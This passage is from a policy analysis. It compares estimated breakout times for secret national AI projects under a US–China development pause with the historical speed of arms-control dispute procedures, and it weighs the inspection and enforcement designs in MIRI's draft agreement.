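Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what real countries can do. The six-month lag and the initial 12-month catch-up time are inputs taken from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Gan fitted the strength of diffusion to match them, so the 81% follows from the chosen catch-up time and is not independent evidence for it. Gan also assumed values for the growth of compute, the payoffs and the price of monitoring. The model adds an account of how the catch-up time shrinks and how much that matters.

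Some of the assumptions barely affect the result. In the main version, the leader takes 18 months at full speed to go from the Automated Coder to what forecasters call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which surpasses human scientists in every field. When Gan doubles this to 36 months, the limit on the agreement moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The definition of a decisive lead matters much more. In the model, the follower wins once it passes the level at which the leader stopped. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the whole 36 months, the follower overtakes, but the leader still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster after the scheduled restart. If the winner is instead whoever reaches TED-AI first, the follower in the main example never breaks out. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use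 it before the leader catches up, for example to carry out cyberattacks that the leader cannot stop.

### How large the lead is today

In a paper for a 2026 workshop, Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months for the same lead. Neither estimate covers how much compute each country could put into a breakout.

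Gan's formula shows how the lag and the compute combine for a follower that relies entirely on its own research. The figures below apply it to a secret project that starts on the first day of a pause.

| Follower's lag | With the leader's compute | With half of it | With a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 3.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
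| 7 months | 5.0 months | 6.7 months | 8.8 months |

With a seven-month lag, the follower takes longer than the critical window of 6.89 months to catch up only if it has less than about half the leader's compute. With a three-month lag, it catches up within that window even with a quarter of the leader's compute.

The measured lead could be wrong in either direction. Comparisons of released models miss any the leader has withheld, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the true lead may be larger. But if a rival stole the leader's model, the lead could disappear almost immediately.

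A month of lead represents more progress when research moves faster, so a follower that remains seven months behind falls further behind in ability as research accelerates. Progress did accelerate in 2026. The AI Futures Project reported that over the previous three to five months, AI systems had improved at long programming tasks faster than it had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project's forecasting, had thought that a system would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, before it could automate coding. He cut this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

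Forecasters remain very unsure how quickly AI would improve after that. According to Gan, the project's median forecasts for the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI range from 9 to 18 months. But the same forecasts give a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years in the fastest case, or 15.5 years in the slowest.

### Plan A's estimate of more than a decade

The longest estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. It presents the proposal as a scenario called Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal on 9 July 2026.

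In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They register their chips, move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and make AI research public. Development continues under a shared limit until 2035, when they pause it with AI at about the level of the best human experts. They restart in 2040. Plan A's authors put the chance of this or something like it at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

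Plan A assumes that both governments will cheat if they can. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could account for about 98.5% of existing chips. He supposes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses those chips to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculated that China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage this way.

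The main reason is a shortage of compute. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project wrote that a secret programme would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement, even if its government had prepared well. It would also struggle to stay hidden, or to use the powerful legal AI systems for its research without the monitors noticing. The project's best guess was a roughly 10% chance that such a programme would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040. The project therefore thinks a secret programme might succeed in under a decade, though it considers this unlikely.

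Critics have challenged the estimate on several grounds. One commenter argued that a world with millions of expert-level AI systems would produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the regulations. A member of the project replied that legal research would be transparent and tightly regulated, and that illegal research would have too few chips. This answers the worry about a secret programme, but the commenter was concerned that humans would lose control of the legal AI systems.

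Another commenter asked what would happen if a secret programme discovered a much more efficient design, perhaps one modelled on the brain. The project's member replied that such leaps are rare and that people have long tried to build brain-like AI without success, but conceded that advances in neuroscience might make it easier. Alexander also accepts that the hardware needed for dangerous AI will shrink over time. He writes that if it eventually fits in a university laboratory, an agreement that does not depend on trust will become impossible. The estimate of a decade therefore depends partly on algorithms improving slowly, but the plan makes new research available to everyone, including cheats.

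The estimate also covers only secret violations. Tom Davidson, another critic, worries that Plan A would leave the world with a huge stock of chips that governments could turn to AI research if the agreement broke down, a problem he calls "dry tinder". A government that walked out openly could use its declared data centres and would not be limited to 1.5% of its chips. A member of the project put the chance that the agreement would collapse or badly weaken before a secret programme could succeed at about 50%. The project's answer relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent aimed at the data centres.

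The AI Futures Project argued that a secret programme would not be worth starting because its chance of success was below 10%. A reader of the project's blog objected that China might want an agreement simply to slow the United States down, and would then lose little by also cheating. If so, a long breakout time would not discourage cheating, but it would still give the other side time to respond.

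### The case for a very short breakout

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that automated AI research could make breakout times very short, but it gives no figure. It lists the breakout times for secret chip production and secret data centres among the questions that still need research.

Their warning rests on the possibility of a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI mainly by finding better algorithms, without automating the design or production of chips. A small hidden stock of chips might then be enough to gain a decisive lead. Whether such an explosion could happen depends on how many experiments researchers must run to find better algorithms, since experiments use compute. Barnett and Scher treat this as an open question too, and add that progress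 could slow if good ideas become harder to find.

Finke's figure of four months is the fastest construction time so far for a large AI data centre, but it covers only one step of a breakout. An outsider that already had the chips would still have to train a model after the building was finished. Finke also assumes that the agreement's limit is low enough for a single data centre to reach it. The fastest planned construction time for a larger, one-gigawatt centre is 12 months.

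A violator that already had a suitable data centre could skip this step, and construction might become faster if the agreement restricted smaller sites. Some breakouts could therefore take less than four months. The four-month figure is also not an estimate of how long a complete breakout would take.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates measure different things:

| Source | Time | Violator | End point |
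|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | About 4 months | Outsider that already has the chips | A finished data centre |
| Gan, equal compute | 4.4 months at the start of a pause | Rival six months behind, with no outside help | The level at which the leader stopped |
| Gan, main example | 12 months at the start, 5.74 after two years | Weaker rival six months behind, learning from the leader | The level at which the leader stopped |
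| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | "Very short", with no figure | Country whose AI can automate AI research | Whatever the agreement prohibits |
| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | More than 10 years | Secret project with 1.5% of existing chips | A decisive strategic advantage |

Gan's 12 months and Plan A's decade differ mainly because Gan's follower keeps gaining compute and has less far to go. The violators are otherwise similar. By itself, the follower in Gan's main example does as much research as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute, which is close to the 1.5% of chips that China hides in Alexander's account.

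A rough calculation with Gan's equations separates the two effects. Gan reports only the 12-month figure in the top left of this table, and the other three come from changing the assumptions. All four figures assume that the leader remains paused.

| Follower's compute | Time to reach the leader's level | Time to reach TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 12 months | About 4 years |
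| Stays fixed | About 15 months | About 21 years |

Holding the follower's compute constant makes little difference to how soon it catches up, because at first it mostly learns from the leader. After that it must do all the research itself, so gaining a decisive lead takes four years if its compute grows and 21 if it doesn't.

Plan A's secret project is closer to the bottom right of the table, because inspectors would keep it from getting most newly made chips. It would probably need less than 21 years, because the legal projects would keep advancing until 2035 and would publish what they learned. "More than a decade" is therefore a plausible figure only for a country that cannot obtain many new chips.

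Both estimates rely on the assumption that a project with few chips must be slow, which Barnett and Scher's warning calls into question. In Gan's model, a follower with 1.7% of the leader's compute still works at 13% of the leader's speed. If AI systems could find better algorithms with very few experiments, the hidden project might work almost as fast as the leader had. It would then make up its six-month lag in about six months, and could reach TED-AI in a year or two more. This danger would be smaller under an agreement that began before AI could automate its own research and kept AI from reaching that point.

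## Whether past procedures would be fast enough for an AI agreement

If a violator needed ten years to gain a decisive lead, other governments could argue for as long as they did over the Krasnoyarsk radar and still respond in time. If the violator needed a year or less, all the past disputes would have ended too late. The written rules allowed governments to resolve disputes much faster than they did, and some of those rules would be fast enough even if a violator needed only four or five months.

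### Dispute times against breakout times

Four breakout times cover most of the published range. Three come from Gan's model, in which a rival with as much compute as the leader breaks out in 4.4 months and a weaker rival in 12 months, or 5.74 months if it waits two years before cheating. The fourth, ten years, represents Astral Codex Ten's figure of more than a decade for a small secret project.

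The comparison below first subtracts an assumed two months for detection. This is optimistic by past standards, since the Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed for at least two years.

The rest of the breakout time has to cover everything from detection to outcome:

| Dispute | Months from detection to outcome | Procedural minimum in months |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 82 | 6 |
| 9M729 missile | About 93 | 6 |
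| Iran's safeguards, 2002–2006 | 52 | About 0.5 |
| Iran's safeguards, 2019–2026 | 87–92 | About 0.5 |
| Snapback | About 74 | 2.1, or perhaps 1 |

Setting these times against the four breakout times gives the following result:

| Breakout time | Months left after detection | Disputes that would have ended in time | Procedural minimums that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 2.4 | None | IAEA Board, snapback |
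| 5.74 months | 3.7 | None | IAEA Board, snapback |
| 12 months | 10 | None | All |
| 10 years | 118 | All | All |

Even the shortest dispute took five times as long as the 12-month case would allow. In the ten-year case, the disputes would end in time only if violations were detected reasonably promptly. The 9M729 dispute lasted about 133 months from the first flight tests to the end of the INF Treaty, so a ten-year project started at the same time as the tests would have finished about a year before the treaty ended.

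Even resolving a dispute in time would not always have reversed the violation. Only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended with the violator giving up what it had built. A hidden AI project could continue under sanctions, as Iran's enrichment programme did.

The minimum times for these procedures look better. Snapback's 65 days would fit the 4.4-month case with about eight days to spare. The IAEA Board's two weeks would fit easily but would only bring the case to the Security Council, which would still have to agree on a response. Six months' notice of withdrawal would fit the 12-month case but neither of the shorter ones.

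### How much depends on detection

The results for the shorter cases depend heavily on the assumed two-month detection delay. The next table shows the longest detection delay, in months, that would still leave time for each procedure. It includes the four months' notice that Finke recommends for an AI agreement.

| Procedure | 4.4-month breakout | 5.74-month breakout | 12-month breakout | Ten-year breakout |
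|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback, Council stage only (30 days) | 3.4 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 119 |
| Snapback, all stages (65 days) | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 118 |
| Withdrawal on four months' notice | 0.4 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 116 |
| Withdrawal on six months' notice | Too slow | Too slow | 6.0 | 114 |
| Shortest past dispute (52 months) | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow | 68 |
| Longest past dispute (93 months) | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow | 27 |

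If detection took three months instead of two, the full snapback procedure would finish about three weeks too late in the 4.4-month case. If detection took four months, the procedure would also finish too late in the 5.74-month case. If detection took a year, none of these procedures would be fast enough except in the ten-year case.

Nobody knows how soon inspectors would discover a secret AI project. In Gan's main example, they take 18 months on average, even with the most monitoring that the two countries would pay for. For the full snapback procedure to work in the 4.4-month case, inspectors would have to discover the project within 2.3 months, and at that rate they would have about a 12% chance of doing so. In the 12-month case, they would have 9.9 months and a 42% chance.

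In the example, a 42% chance of discovering the project in time would be enough to deter cheating, since the threshold is 32%. If the injured country had to give six months' notice before responding, that chance would fall to 28%, which is too low to deter cheating. A response can therefore take no longer than about five months if the agreement is to be worthwhile even on its first day.

The limit tightens as the follower needs less time to catch up. Based on interpolation between Gan's figures, a 65-day response would support the agreement for about ten months, and a four-month response would support it for just under four months.

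### Responding before the dispute is settled

Once a government is convinced that a rival is cheating on an AI agreement, it can resume its own development before the dispute ends, as the leader does in Gan's model. The relevant measure is therefore response time, from detection to the first step that protects the injured country, rather than resolution time, which runs to the end of the dispute. A dispute could last seven years without doing much harm if the injured country protected itself in the second month.

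Response time is the better measure for an AI agreement, but states were slow to respond even when they could act alone. After first telling Congress about the 9M729, the United States took about 73 months to announce missile research that the INF Treaty had always allowed. It never used its right to leave the ABM Treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The E3 waited more than five years before going to the Security Council, although any one of the three could have gone alone.

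Governments acted quickly once they had decided to. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty on the day it gave notice of withdrawal. A government that claims the right to suspend an agreement after a material breach may not need to wait out the notice period, so the six months listed in the tables may overstate the delay. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites one day after the IAEA Board's 2025 finding, but this was 28 months after American officials had estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

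An AI violation might frighten governments into deciding sooner, but they would still need the means to respond. When the INF Treaty ended, the United States had no intermediate-range missile ready to deploy, despite 20 months of research. A country that had paused AI development might have a similar problem if its research teams had broken up or it had dismantled its largest data centres.

The agreement could also prevent a country from restarting. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, which is at least as long as three of the four breakout times. During those months, the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A government that left to answer a rival's cheating would therefore lose the means to do so. Scher and colleagues intend this because they think superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who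 built it.

Their draft instead allows what it calls protective actions. On "credible evidence" of a serious violation, a party could sabotage the offending project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in an emergency, it would normally have to try milder measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The agreement's governing council would review the action but would not have to approve it beforehand. The procedure could therefore require almost no delay before such a response. But the injured country might have to attack a nuclear-armed state, and it could be wrong about the evidence.

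### The cost of a wrong accusation

In Gan's model, inspectors' findings are always true. A real government might restart its development because of a false finding, and its innocent rival would probably restart too.

In the model's scenario, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the beginning. A 36-month pause reduces it to 2.3%, because both countries continue their safety research during the pause. If a false alarm ended the pause after 12 months, the risk would be 27%, and after 24 months it would be 7%. A false alarm therefore adds the most risk early in the pause. These figures assume that the danger ends when either country reaches TED-AI. If the other country's project stayed dangerous until it also reached TED-AI, the risk after a 24-month pause would be 79%.

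Gan's payoffs also indicate how sure a government should be before it restarts. If it keeps waiting, it gets 2.5 if the rival is complying and 0.6 if the rival is cheating. If it restarts, both countries race and it gets 1.0. It should restart only if

0.6*q* + 2.5(1 − *q*) < 1.0

where *q* is the probability that the rival is cheating. This requires *q* to be above about 79%. The payoffs are invented, but the result illustrates why a government might reasonably spend time checking a suspicion that is more likely true than false.

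The Reagan administration took six months to conclude that the Krasnoyarsk radar was "almost certainly" a violation, even though it had pictures of a huge building that could not be moved. If a government took two months to detect an AI violation and another six to reach a judgment, it would have four months left before the violator gained its lead in the 12-month case. In the two shorter cases, the violator would already have its lead.

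Evidence about AI could easily be less clear. The AI Futures Project estimated how much of the world's AI compute China could hide "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation" if it began a year before an agreement. The project's 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4%, as quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the project's unanswered questions. American officials might therefore have reason to suspect a violation for years without being sure enough to act.

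More intrusive monitoring would help settle doubts about compliance, but an article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that it would also expose strategically valuable secrets. If the parties limited monitoring to protect those secrets, some uncertainty would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could cite that uncertainty to demand more assurance.

Even a government that was certain of a violation might not restart development. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. Until then, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, because the follower knows that the leader won't restart even if inspectors discover it. At the baseline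 price of monitoring, the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. ElBaradei faced a milder form of this problem in 2003, when he feared driving Iran out of the NPT.

### Deadlines for the accused, none for the council

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that sets some deadlines in hours. They hope the process will be fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before taking protective action.

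An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the ruling. A technical body would do the monitoring and share everything it learned with both governments.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Accused country acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours |
| Accused country explains itself | 5 days |
| Executive Council decides whether to call an inspection | None |
| Accused country lets inspectors into the site | 24 hours after the Council's call |
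| Inspectors finish their work and report | None |
| Executive Council decides whether there was a violation | None |
| Executive Council chooses a response | None |

The five-day deadline is adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved that limit because developments in AI can spread quickly, and they suggest even five days may be too long.

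The explanation and the opening of the site would together take about six days, less than 5% of the shortest breakout time, so shortening them further would save very little time. In past disputes, the accused often answered promptly, as Soviet officials did over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but their answers did not bring the dispute closer to an end.

The long delays would probably occur in the Executive Council, which would have no deadline and would need consensus to call an inspection. The United States and China would be its only members, so in a dispute between them, the accused government could block an inspection of its own site and then a finding against itself. The Council could hardly be neutral in such a dispute, though MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes it as a possible "neutral arbitrator". The Council would resemble the Standing Consultative Commission, where neither side could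 overrule the other. It would work better in a dispute over a third country, since the two powers would only have to agree with each other.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the AI draft's inspections, avoids this problem by requiring a vote to stop an inspection rather than to start one. Under Article IX, an inspection that one state demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The AI draft shortens the Convention's deadline for explanations but leaves out this rule, which would save far more time.

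The draft also lacks an advantage that the IAEA had in North Korea in 1993, when refusing access was itself a violation. Under the AI draft, a Council member could veto an inspection without breaking any rule. The other government would probably take the veto as a sign of guilt, but it would have no finding to show its allies.

The draft would make disputes simpler in other ways. Any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developers said their purpose was. This would avoid an argument about purpose like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Both powers would also keep their own intelligence programmes, so either could reach its own conclusion while the Council was deadlocked.

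### Starting the clock without a vote

The final stage of snapback ended when Resolution 2231 prescribed, but the earlier stages took 2,053 days instead of 35. An automatic penalty in an AI agreement would save no time if governments could extend the first stage in the same way. Even if the drafters forbade extensions, a government could delay its complaint, as the United States did for about 18 months over the 9M729 missile.

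Drafters could try to force an early decision by making the right to respond expire. The E3 finally used snapback when they were about to lose it. An AI agreement could give a government 60 days from its first evidence of a violation to complain or drop the matter. This would discourage governments from saving complaints as bargaining tools, but it would also encourage them to complain on weak evidence. The other parties might also be unable to tell when the 60 days had begun, because only the government itself would know when it first had evidence.

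Deadlines could instead run from a recorded event. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* mentions a partial precedent, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would authorise inspections to investigate events detected by remote sensors but is not on track to enter into force. In an AI agreement, the event might be a monitored data centre ceasing to send data, a count finding chips missing, or a guard turning inspectors away. Governments would have to agree beforehand on which events would start the deadlines, but no government would then have to decide to accuse another.

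False alarms would be the main drawback. Suppose a country has 500 monitored sites, and faulty equipment causes a false alarm at each one once every ten years. The country would have about 50 false alarms a year. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, so false alarms alone could use up the limit by the end of May. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

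Triggers at declared sites would also do little to reveal a data centre a government had secretly built with undeclared chips. Spies and whistleblowers would be more likely to discover it, and someone would have to judge whether to believe them.

The AI draft already makes any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations depend on permission instead of on a complaint. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, so delay hurts the developer, who cannot start. By contrast, an emergency change to the limits by the technical body's director lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A government that opposed the change could simply wait for it to lapse, whereas under snapback waiting let the sanctions return.

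Chips could enforce a similar rule. Scher and colleagues describe hardware locks that would shut down AI chips unless several countries kept renewing their approval, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. With the locks, a government that suspected a violation could decline to renew without winning a vote or waiting out a notice period. Their draft leaves out both devices and keeps to milder methods of deterrence. Each country would have to let a rival shut down computers its economy might depend on, and an error or a hacker might also shut them down. Undeclared chips without the locks would keep running, although the violator would lose the use of its legal ones.

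The agreement could also require frequent renewal. If a pause lapsed every four months unless both countries extended it, a government that suspected a violation could let it end without having to prove one. Finke warns that AI companies would know the expiry date in advance, so they could time their lobbying and prepare to resume development. Both governments would also have to renew the agreement three times a year, and a change of leadership or an unrelated dispute could end it.

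A false alarm would do less harm if it triggered an automatic inspection instead of an automatic penalty, because the inspection would cause a few days of disruption and expose some secrets. Governments would still have to decide how to respond to what the inspectors found. In the 4.4-month case, if detection took two months and the inspection took a week, they would have about nine weeks to decide on a response and carry it out. The IAEA Board took just over seven weeks to reach its 1993 finding against North Korea, its fastest in the contested cases described here.
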